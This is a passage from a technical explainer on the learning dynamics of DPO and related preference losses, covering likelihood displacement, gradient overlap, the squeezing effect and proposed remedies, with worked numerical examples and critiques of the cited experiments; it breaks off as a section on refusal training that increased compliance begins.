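A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the parameters by $\eta c\,(g_w - g_l)$. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with this step (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This is the first-order approximation, and it gives

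$$\delta_w \approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \delta_l \approx \eta c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The squared length of a response's own gradient moves it in the intended direction. The inner product, if it is positive, works against that movement in both cases. Subtracting the two changes gives

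$$\delta_w - \delta_l \approx \eta c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2 \ge 0$$

so to first order the margin cannot shrink. The two log-probabilities can still move in three ways:

- They separate, with the chosen one rising and the rejected one falling, if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.
- Both fall if the inner product is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$.
- Both rise if the inner product is larger than $\|g_l\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$.

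An invented model with only two parameters is enough to produce all three. The table uses ηc = 0.01.

| | Separate | Both fall | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_w$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| $g_l$ | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Inner product | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Change in chosen log-probability | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
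| Change in rejected log-probability | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Change in margin | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

In the middle column, $g_w - g_l$ is (−2, 0), so the step lowers the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. Both responses' log-probabilities depend on the first parameter, the rejected one twice as strongly, so lowering it widens the margin but also reduces the chosen response's log-probability.

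The conditions are easier to use with the cosine similarity ρ, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. Both log-probabilities fall when ρ is greater than $\|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$. In the TL;DR runs, ρ was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so both would fall if the rejected gradient were more than about 11 to 25 per cent longer than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer, but they don't give the lengths for the two models separately, so it remains unclear why the log-probabilities moved in different directions for Mistral and Llama-3.

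The formula describes how a training step on one pair affects that same pair. The TL;DR curves average over held-out pairs, whose log-probabilities change only because the model uses the same parameters for them as for the training pairs. The formula therefore explains how chosen and rejected log-probabilities can move together, but it does not predict a particular curve.

If both curves fall for a long stretch, the likely reason is that the two gradients overlap heavily and the rejected one usually has the larger norm. We can't infer from this whether the model's summaries got worse, because the calculation uses no generated summaries and Yuan and colleagues did not assess any. It also isn't obvious which direction would be better for TL;DR. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both answers come from models that are still in training, as in the procedure TL;DR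 was built for. They worry more about chosen answers written by a stronger model or a human expert, which should not lose probability, and about unsafe rejected answers, which become more likely when both curves rise, even as the loss improves.

### Why learning stops on both responses

Both changes contain the same coefficient, $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin change $m$ is zero. It falls to 0.02 when $m$ is 14, to 0.0007 at 50 and to 0.000005 at 100, by which point the pair hardly affects the model.

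The coefficient depends only on the margin, so it shrinks as the margin grows, whether the chosen response has risen or fallen in log-probability. Suppose the gradients in the invented model never change, and training continues until the margin has grown by 50. In the first column, the chosen response has gained 25 and the rejected one has lost 25. In the second, the chosen response has lost 50 and the rejected one 100. In the third, they have gained 100 and 50. The coefficient is equally small in all three cases, so in the second, DPO's gradient does almost nothing to recover the 50 that the chosen response lost.

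A larger β makes the push stronger at first, but it fades sooner. With β = 0.5, the coefficient starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.0005 by a margin change of 14.

Pairs with small or negative margins continue to produce substantial updates. A pair that the model has moved 14 in the wrong direction has a coefficient of 0.08, four times that of a pair it has moved 14 in the right direction. These updates also affect the other pairs, so the average curves can keep moving after most pairs have stopped contributing much. When the curves flatten, it may mean only that the margins have become large or the learning rate has run down, not that the model has reached its best answers.

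### When the gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues first looked at the simplest case, in which each response is a single token and training changes only the model's last layer. If the model considers $M$ tokens equally likely, and $h$ is the internal state from which it predicts the token, then

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = -\frac{\|h\|^2}{M}, \qquad \|g_w\|^2 = \|g_l\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\|h\|^2$$

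The inner product is negative because the two tokens share the same total probability, so raising one tends to lower the other. Under these assumptions, the chosen token must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it. But Razin and colleagues saw chosen single-token answers lose probability in real models, where training also changes the layers below the last one.

Shared words have the opposite effect. They add to the inner product because their gradients are similar in both answers, as they are for the identical text after a changed number in the mathematics pairs.

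To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. After SFT, they ran DPO with three answer formats: "Positive" or "Negative" alone, the same words followed by "sentiment", and the same words followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen answer's probability rose with the one-word format, fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity between the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers was negative for one-word answers and increased with the length of the shared ending. At the token level, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those for identical words were close to parallel in some cases.

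The order of the results fits the theory, but the signs do not. Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen answer's log-probability fell even though the first-order condition for it to rise was satisfied with both endings. They suggest that the approximation is too loose. This is a serious limitation, because measuring the gradients in a real run does not reliably predict whether that log-probability will rise or fall, even for a tiny model with answers of a few words.

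### Changing the balance between the two pushes

DPO pushes on the two responses with equal weight. Other losses use unequal weights, $a_w$ for the chosen response and $a_l$ for the rejected one, and the first-order changes become

$$\delta_w \approx \eta\,\big(a_w\|g_w\|^2 - a_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \delta_l \approx \eta\,\big(a_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - a_l\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

A higher ratio $a_w/a_l$ makes it easier for the log-probability of the chosen response to rise and harder for that of the rejected response to fall. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses on TL;DR with the same two models. The four losses that explicitly reward or protect the chosen response, including DPO-Positive, consistently raised its log-probability, as expected from the formula.

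They also proposed two remedies but did not test them. Normalised Preference Optimization divides each gradient by its own length before subtracting. The changes in log-probability are then proportional to $\|g_w\|(1-\rho)$ for the chosen response and $-\|g_l\|(1-\rho)$ for the rejected one, so to first order the chosen log-probability always rises and the rejected one always falls. However, both changes become very small when the gradients are nearly parallel. Sparse Preference Optimization works on individual tokens. It learns a mask that keeps the tokens that distinguish the two answers, with a penalty for keeping too many.

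*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) extended the analysis to losses that have no shared margin. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities has an update of the form $a_w g_w - a_l g_l$. The model and the data determine the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$, and the choice of loss affects only the weights $a_w$ and $a_l$. Some of these weights appear below.

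| Loss | Weight on the chosen response | Weight on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
| IPO, which aims at a fixed margin $m^*$ | $2(m^* - m)$ | $2(m^* - m)$ |
| CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m') + \lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m')$ |
| DIL-BCE, which scores each response in its own term | $\sigma(-d(y_w))$ | $\sigma(d(y_l))$ |

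For CPO, $m'$ is the margin between the two log-probabilities without the reference model, and λ is the weight of the likelihood term. DIL-BCE behaves very differently from DPO when the chosen response has lost probability. At the invented checkpoint A introduced earlier, where $d(y_w)$ was −6 and $d(y_l)$ was −20, DPO's two weights were both about 0.02. DIL-BCE would push the chosen response up with a weight of 0.998 and barely push the rejected one.

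When ρ is positive, the chosen response holds steady or rises, and the rejected one holds steady or falls, if the ratio of the weights lies in the range

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{a_w}{a_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both log-probabilities fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. In the invented model's "both fall" column, it runs only from 1.80 to 1.89, well above DPO's ratio of 1. Doubling the weight on the chosen response would overshoot the band, raising both log-probabilities by 0.01 and leaving the margin unchanged. A fixed bonus for the chosen response can therefore make both rise instead of fall.

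Chen and colleagues also say that the drag from the rejected response causes the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability towards the most likely one. But their equations track only the two responses in the pair, so they can't show which output gains probability.

Their remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio near $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. Normalised Preference Optimization would produce the same ratio. The procedure estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer and smooths them over recent steps. It then multiplies the chosen weight by a factor and divides the rejected weight by the same factor. The loss value doesn't change.

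In the "both fall" example, calibration would raise the chosen log-probability by about 0.002 and lower the rejected one by 0.003. Both would then move in the right direction, but the margin would grow only about a ninth as fast as under plain DPO because the two gradients are almost parallel.

### Calibrated runs and their benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues trained models with 410 million to seven billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Without calibration, DPO on the Pythia models often fell below the band and lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, while CPO tended to move towards or above the upper edge and could raise both. With calibration, training more often kept the chosen log-probability steady and lowered the rejected one, though not at every step.

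The standard test scores are averages over six tests for the seven-billion-parameter models and four for Pythia-2.8B. DDRO in the table is another loss with a separate term for each of the two responses.

| Model | Loss | Average without calibration (%) | Average with calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
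| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

The 12-point gain from calibration for DPO on Mistral-7B comes mostly from avoiding a failed run, since the model averaged 36.13 before any of this training. The failure is strange because the DPO model without calibration scored 22.70 per cent on ARC, about what guessing would achieve, but 37.60 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above its score before training. After a second epoch, the average was 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The failure looks more like one unstable run, or a fault in the evaluation, than a typical result of DPO. Nearly all the other Mistral runs ended within half a point of the original model, so they provide little evidence about the value of calibration.

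On Pythia-2.8B, calibration raised DPO's score by nearly two points but lowered DDRO's. DDRO had the highest average of the uncalibrated runs, even though its weights lay visibly outside the band. The standard errors on individual tests reach 1.7 points or more, so the ranking is uncertain, but a high score clearly did not require the preferred pattern of log-probabilities.

The best evidence for calibration comes from generated answers. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the calibrated Pythia-2.8B model trained with DPO had a win rate of 70.56 per cent against a baseline. The calibrated DIL-BCE model, whose log-probabilities were already well behaved before calibration, reached 51.43 per cent. This is what one would expect if correcting the balance improves answers. But calibration also changes the size of the updates and how fast the margin grows, so the comparison doesn't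 isolate the effect of a higher chosen log-probability.

### A chosen curve that rises and then falls

The band and the direction of a curve can both change from step to step. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit rewards while training InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first but fell markedly after about step 1,000, which is roughly a tenth of the way through an epoch at 32 pairs per batch.

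The chosen reward ended near +2 and the rejected reward near −25, which at β = 0.1 correspond to a Δchosen of about +20 and a Δrejected of about −250. Anyone who compared only the final checkpoint with the reference model would correctly conclude that the chosen responses had gained probability, but would miss the long decline, as would anyone who stopped measuring at step 1,000. Evaluators should therefore measure Δchosen at regular intervals and report its highest value along with its last.

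At the final reward margin of 27, the coefficient for a pair has shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Such a pair has almost no effect on the model, so any further movement must come from pairs with much smaller margins.

ACPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, weakens the push on the rejected response once the margin is large enough:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \alpha\,\hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \tau}{\hat r(y_l)}$$

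The target τ is 0.1 times the combined number of tokens in the two answers. ACPO treats α as a constant when computing gradients and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. For two answers of 100 tokens each, τ is 20. If their rewards are +5 and −20, the margin of 25 exceeds the target, and α is 0.75. The ratio of the weights in Chen and colleagues' analysis is 1/α, so ACPO raises it from about 1.05 to as much as 3.3 as training proceeds. However, ACPO doesn't measure the gradients, so the ratio may fall outside the band.

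In the 2026 experiments, the chosen reward stayed near +10 under ACPO and the rejected reward settled near −20. The final margin was about 30, slightly larger than under DPO. The table lists test scores for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (recognising which objects are in an image), out of 100 | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.22 |
| MM-IFEval (following instructions), out of 1 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.570 |
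| OCRBench v2, English (reading text in images), out of 1 | 0.456 | 0.479 | 0.485 |

Huang and colleagues argue that the falling chosen reward makes the model rely on habits of language instead of the image, and the drop on POPE is consistent with this. But the same DPO run improved at following instructions and reading text. When they had Gemini compare the models' answers, it usually preferred ACPO's to DPO's. However, they told Gemini to reward similarity to the chosen answer, which favours a method designed to keep chosen answers probable. They tested only the finished models on the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the loss on POPE came before or after the chosen reward began to decline. Testing the checkpoint from step 1,000 as well would have helped to settle this.

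## Scoring unrelated text during training: the Ren and Sutherland experiments

Training a model on a preference pair also changes the probabilities of text outside the pair, because the same parameters determine them all. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) measured this effect by scoring 14 kinds of response to the same prompts during SFT and DPO. Under DPO, nearly all of them became less likely, including sensible answers that the training never used, while the model's most likely next tokens became much more likely.

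### Fourteen responses to each prompt

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH (conversations with an assistant) and UltraFeedback. They picked 500 of the training prompts at random and collected the following responses to each.

| Group | Responses |
|---|---|
| Answers to the prompt | The model's own answer before any fine-tuning; the chosen answer; the rejected answer; three rewritings of each of the last two |
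| Fluent text that does not answer the prompt | The chosen answer to another training prompt; the chosen answer to a test prompt; an unrelated sentence with as many words as the chosen answer |
| Scrambled text | The words of the chosen answer in random order; the words of an unrelated sentence in random order |

The model wrote one of the three rewritings itself, using the original answer as a guide. ChatGPT wrote the other two. It was told to keep the meaning but change the words in one, and to keep the format but change the meaning in the other. It didn't always manage to change the meaning. In the published example, the rejected answer includes an offer of more help if the user describes their situation, and so does the version that should have a different meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that the format-keeping versions were usually more probable than the meaning-keeping ones, and took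 this as a sign that SFT teaches format more than meaning. That conclusion is doubtful if many of the format-keeping versions also kept the meaning.

Ren and Sutherland trained small models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. During SFT, they scored the probe set every 25 updates, or every 100 examples, since each update used four examples. They averaged the log-probability of each kind of response over the 500 prompts. They also ran similar experiments with DPO.

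All 14 responses come after the same prompt, even those that answer a different one. The chosen and rejected answers are training data, so strictly speaking they are not probe responses. The answer to another training prompt is a borderline case, because the model trains on that text but never as a response to this prompt.

### How one update changes other predictions

Suppose the model takes one gradient step with learning rate η on a training example $u$, and we want to know how its predictions change for another example $o$. If the response is a single token, the change is approximately

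$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The left-hand side is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

- $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In SFT it is $\pi - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. A step against this gradient raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.
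- $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix that transfers the change from the training example to the other example. It multiplies the gradients of the two examples' logits with respect to the model's parameters. If the two sets of logits depend on the parameters in similar ways, $K$ is large and the update has a strong effect on the other example.
- $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. If every logit rises by 1, for example, no probability changes.

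Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike and $K$ is large.

For a longer response, every token of the training text contributes a term of this kind, and the terms add up. DPO has one set of terms for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, with opposite signs:

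$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, A\,\big(K_w G_w - K_l G_l\big), \qquad G_w = c\,(\pi_w - e_w), \quad G_l = c\,(\pi_l - e_l)$$

Here $c$ is again $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The first-order changes for a single pair in the summarisation analysis are the special case where the scored text is the chosen or rejected response.

To draw conclusions about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly for the digit network. The size of $K$ changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits by influence was fairly steady after a messy first phase of about 30 epochs. Computing $K$ for a language model takes too much compute, so they calculated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in log-probability. The bound behaved similarly, but $K$ could vary a lot above a stable lower bound, so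 the evidence for language models is indirect.

### Scores during SFT and DPO

The trends were similar across the models.

| Response | During SFT on the chosen answers | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | Rises throughout | Rises at first, then falls |
| ChatGPT rewritings of the chosen answer | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the chosen answer |
| Rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its rewritings |
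| ChatGPT rewritings of the rejected answer | Fall about as fast as the model's original answer | Fall faster than the rewritings of the chosen answer |
| Answer to another training prompt | Rises, but more slowly than the chosen answer | Falls |
| Answer to a test prompt; unrelated sentence | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall |
| Scrambled text | Falls throughout | Falls |

During SFT, each update raises the probability of text outside the training set that resembles the chosen answer, and lowers the probability of all other text, because probabilities must sum to one. Scrambled text resembles the chosen answer so little that its probability only falls. Ordinary English resembles it enough to benefit at first, but later loses that benefit.

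Ren and Sutherland attribute this later loss to $G$ shrinking as the model learns the chosen answers, which weakens the upward pull. But the whole formula is proportional to $G$, so a smaller $G$ alone would only slow the curves down. A curve can change direction only if the direction of $G$ or one of the other factors also changes.

The rise in log-probability for answers to other training prompts is more worrying, because those answers are wrong for the prompt being tested. Ren and Sutherland suggest that it could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The log-probabilities are consistent with this, but Ren and Sutherland didn't count such mistakes in generated answers.

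DPO lowered the scores of most responses much faster than SFT did, even with the same learning rate. As expected, rewritings of the chosen answer fell more slowly than rewritings of the rejected one, so some of the preference carried over to text the model never trained on. DPO's upward push on the chosen answer and downward push on the rejected one don't readily explain why almost all the scores fell so quickly.

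Ren and Sutherland therefore measured the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answer, given the true earlier tokens, and added up these values. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. In a 100-token answer, this would mean that the typical probability of the top token rose from 32 to 53 per cent. For comparison, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −130 to −90 during SFT.

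The calculation for this score takes the top token at each step, then continues with the next token of the chosen answer, so the top tokens in sequence aren't an answer that the model wrote and may not even form a sentence. The score shows that the model became more certain at each step, but not which complete answers gained probability. The top tokens also became more probable during SFT, though more slowly.

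### The squeezing effect in one step

Ren and Sutherland call the movement of probability towards the top token the squeezing effect. It follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities, and can be shown with four possible outputs. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the least likely output by one gradient step on the logits, with step size 1.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
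|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability × $e^{\text{change}}$ | 1.093 | 0.405 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| Probability after | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |

The second row comes from the gradient of $\log p_4$ with respect to the logits, which is $e_4 - p$. A step against this gradient adds each output's probability to its logit and subtracts 1 from the logit of output 4. The third row sums to 1.600, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last row.

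An output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than log 1.600, or 0.47. Output 2's logit rises by 0.30, so it loses probability although the update did not target it. Output 1's probability rises by 0.083, of which 0.008 comes from output 4, which had little probability to lose, and 0.075 from outputs 2 and 3. Repeating the step raises output 1's probability to 0.775 and lowers output 2's to 0.187.

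Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a model where only the last layer learns, the output that training pushes down always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. Whether the remaining outputs gain or lose depends on the distribution. If four outputs each start at a probability of 0.25, pushing one down raises the other three equally. The more peaked the distribution and the less likely the targeted output, the more the remaining outputs tend to lose.

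The proofs cover only the downward push on the rejected response. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and when both pushes act after the same earlier tokens, the squeezing disappears because the terms that contain $p$ cancel, leaving only $e_w - e_l$. If output 3 is chosen and output 4 is rejected, the same step size gives the four outputs probabilities of 0.522, 0.261, 0.213 and 0.003, so the top output loses probability.

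Squeezing can therefore come only from positions after the first token at which two answers differ, where the preceding tokens are no longer the same and the upward push doesn't fully cancel the side effects of the downward one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Their theory makes squeezing a plausible explanation for the falling curves, but it doesn't predict how much of the fall squeezing causes.

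In one experiment that supports their explanation, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten epochs of SFT and found that the log-probabilities of the probe responses fell faster after longer SFT. They expected this because SFT makes the distribution more peaked and leaves rejected answers less probable. But Rafailov and colleagues' argument about averages also predicts a steeper fall for chosen answers after SFT, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

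### Pairs that the model wrote itself

Preference pairs are on-policy if the model in training generated both answers, and off-policy if they came from people, other models or a much earlier version of the model. On-policy training often works better, and the squeezing effect may explain why. An off-policy rejected answer may contain many tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, like output 4, whereas an answer the model has just generated mostly contains tokens to which it gave a reasonable probability.

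In the example with four outputs, pushing down output 1 instead of output 4 gives probabilities of 0.439, 0.442, 0.108 and 0.011. The other three outputs all gain, and the distribution becomes flatter. Training on the model's own samples also weakens the push against output 4, because the model produces it only once in 100 draws. On average, the push is a hundredth as strong as with a dataset that always includes it.

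On-policy pairs don't remove the problem entirely. If the model samples output 2 and training pushes it down, the four probabilities become 0.809, 0.110, 0.073 and 0.007, so outputs 3 and 4 lose probability and output 1 gains a lot. Ren and Sutherland tested the idea in a simulation with 50 outputs, but they did not track a probe set during on-policy DPO because the training answers change with every round. They also suspect that on-policy training has benefits unrelated to squeezing.

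### Training on the rejected answers first

If unlikely rejected answers cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by training on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT. They considered this acceptable because many rejected answers are still reasonable, and DPO would push them down quickly anyway.

Ren and Sutherland trained two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. One copy received two epochs of standard SFT and the other two epochs of this extended SFT, and both then received identical DPO. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the probe responses fell more slowly after extended SFT than after standard SFT, and the top-token score ended lower.

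Ren and Sutherland had both models answer 1,000 test questions and used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to judge the answers. The table gives the win rate of the model with extended SFT against the standard one.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Haiku (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the extra training on rejected answers made the model slightly worse. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred the model with the extra training. The size of the benefit differs between the judges, and Claude's 51.5 per cent after two epochs is within sampling error of no difference. The comparison probably understates the benefit because it leaves out degenerate answers, such as endlessly repeated phrases, which Ren and Sutherland write were less common with extended SFT.

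It is less certain that the benefit comes from reduced squeezing. Extended SFT gives the model twice as many answers to learn from, and the extra text may have helped in other ways. A third model, trained on the same number of additional answers from another source, would have made the cause clearer.

Standard DPO also improved the answers while the probe responses lost probability. After four epochs, the model with standard SFT beat its pre-DPO version in 67.3 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 64.1 per cent with Claude. Squeezing may have limited the improvement but didn't prevent it.

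### One pair compared with a whole batch

The Ren and Sutherland curves combine the effects of thousands of updates, so it is hard to see what a single pair does. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of one pair from the combined effect, using 64 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o supplied a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a third, independent answer that a person then edited. The fourth was a copy of the chosen answer, lightly edited with synonyms or different punctuation.

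Ren and Sutherland first took one gradient step on each pair separately, starting from the same model each time. The chosen answer gained probability and the rejected one lost some. The independent answer's probability hardly changed, but the edited copy of the chosen answer also gained probability, although the model had not trained on it.

Next, they took a single step on all 64 pairs together. This time, many of the chosen answers became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic spillover, in which an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of answers with similar meaning in other pairs. These side effects can outweigh the intended effect.

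According to their theory, an answer should gain probability when it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current model predicts. At the start of DPO, the predicted share is one half, so an answer that wins its only comparison should become more probable. But the theory leaves out the effects of one answer on another, and the batch experiment shows that these effects matter.

The experiment doesn't establish that similar meaning is the cause. Kim and colleagues' formula for the batch step sums the gradients of all the pairs, but their description mentions averaging. If they used the sum with the same learning rate, the batch step may have been much longer than any of the isolated steps. A step that is too long can lower the log-probabilities of chosen answers simply because the first-order approximation fails. Using the average would avoid this problem, and comparing batches of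 related and unrelated prompts would test more directly whether meaning matters. Razin and colleagues also showed, with single-token answers, that a single pair can be enough to lower the chosen answer's log-probability.

### Image captions and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied the decomposition to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, weakens the push on rejected answers that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

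$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's mean log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level at which the weight is one half, and τ controls how sharply it changes. With a floor of −3 and τ = 1, for instance, a rejected answer at −5 per token gets a weight of 0.12, and one at −1 gets 0.88.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 10,000 simple image captions and examined its predictions on 1,000 others. After standard DPO, the model often gave its top token more than 80 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 per cent under the new method. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with the cooling weight. These figures extend the evidence for squeezing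 to a much larger model than Ren and Sutherland used.

The new method also produced better captions than DPO, scoring 142.6 against 137.2 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the cooling weight affected this score less than two other parts of the method did, although they give it most of the credit. The score was 141.5 with a fixed weight instead, 137.6 without the modified SFT stage that comes first, and 137.4 when the training kept the easiest rejected captions.

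The description of that SFT stage is also inconsistent. According to the text, the stage stops rejected captions from becoming too improbable, as extended SFT does, but the printed formula penalises the model when those captions become too probable. It is therefore unclear whether the gain from this stage supports Ren and Sutherland's remedy.

Reinforcement learning also pushes down some answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training pushes down those that score below the group's average. Because the model has just written these answers, they contain few very unlikely tokens, which should limit the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland note that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier method on which GRPO builds, also avoids large downward pushes on tokens with very low probability. However, their decomposition assumes fixed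 training answers and doesn't apply directly to either method.

In the caption experiments, GRPO scored 138.2 on CIDEr, against 136.9 for DPO in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO only as a baseline and did not examine its probabilities in the squeezing experiment, so the small difference is weak evidence of how GRPO's negative updates affect the model.

### When a fall in unrelated text matters

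A fall in the probability of scrambled text, or of a fluent answer to the wrong question, is harmless because nobody wants the model to write either. In the Ren and Sutherland experiments, an answer about video games might follow a prompt about cigarette smoke, and a good model should give that answer almost no probability. The rise in its probability during SFT was more concerning than the fall during DPO.

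Under DPO, the log-probabilities of rewordings that kept the chosen answer's meaning fell faster than that of the chosen answer itself, although many of these rewordings would have served the user just as well. This suggests a narrower range of answers, but it doesn't prove damage, because the model may have moved to better answers that the probe set doesn't contain. Rafailov and colleagues' result about averages already predicts some decline for the answers that the model wrote before fine-tuning.

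A single average over all the probe responses would hide these distinctions. Suppose that at one checkpoint the average log-probability has fallen by 2 for the good alternative answers and by 38 for the scrambled texts, and that at another these figures are reversed. With equal numbers of each, Δothers is −20 at both checkpoints, but the good answers have become much less likely only at the second. Scrambled text can easily dominate the average because its log-probability starts so low, at roughly −400 on Anthropic-HH compared with about −130 for the chosen answers. Evaluators should therefore report each group separately.

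The prompt also affects what the score measures. To find out whether preference training has damaged a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, an evaluator should score correct chemistry answers after chemistry questions. Scoring them after an unrelated prompt, as Ren and Sutherland did with answers to other questions, measures how likely the model is to give those answers when they are irrelevant.

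It also helps to use rewritings from more than one source. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on ChatGPT's rewritings, other text by ChatGPT gained more probability than the original answers did, even when its meaning was quite different. If ChatGPT writes all the alternative answers in a probe set, a change in their log-probability may reflect ChatGPT's style as much as their quality.

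## Refusal training that made a model comply: where lost probability goes

A probe set of acceptable answers can show that those answers lost probability, but not which answers gained it. In safety training, the answers that gained probability may be the ones the developers wanted to prevent. In 2024, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but both began to comply more often.

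### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before preference training, $\pi_1$ the model after it, and $\mathcal{L}$ the mean loss over the $N$ training pairs. Displacement has occurred for the dataset if

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_1) < \mathcal{L}(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_1(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) < \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_0(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)$$

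If the reference model is the starting checkpoint, the second condition is the same as Δchosen < 0. For a single pair, it becomes $d(y_w) < 0$. The definition covers only training pairs, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the mean log-probability of chosen responses also fell on test data.

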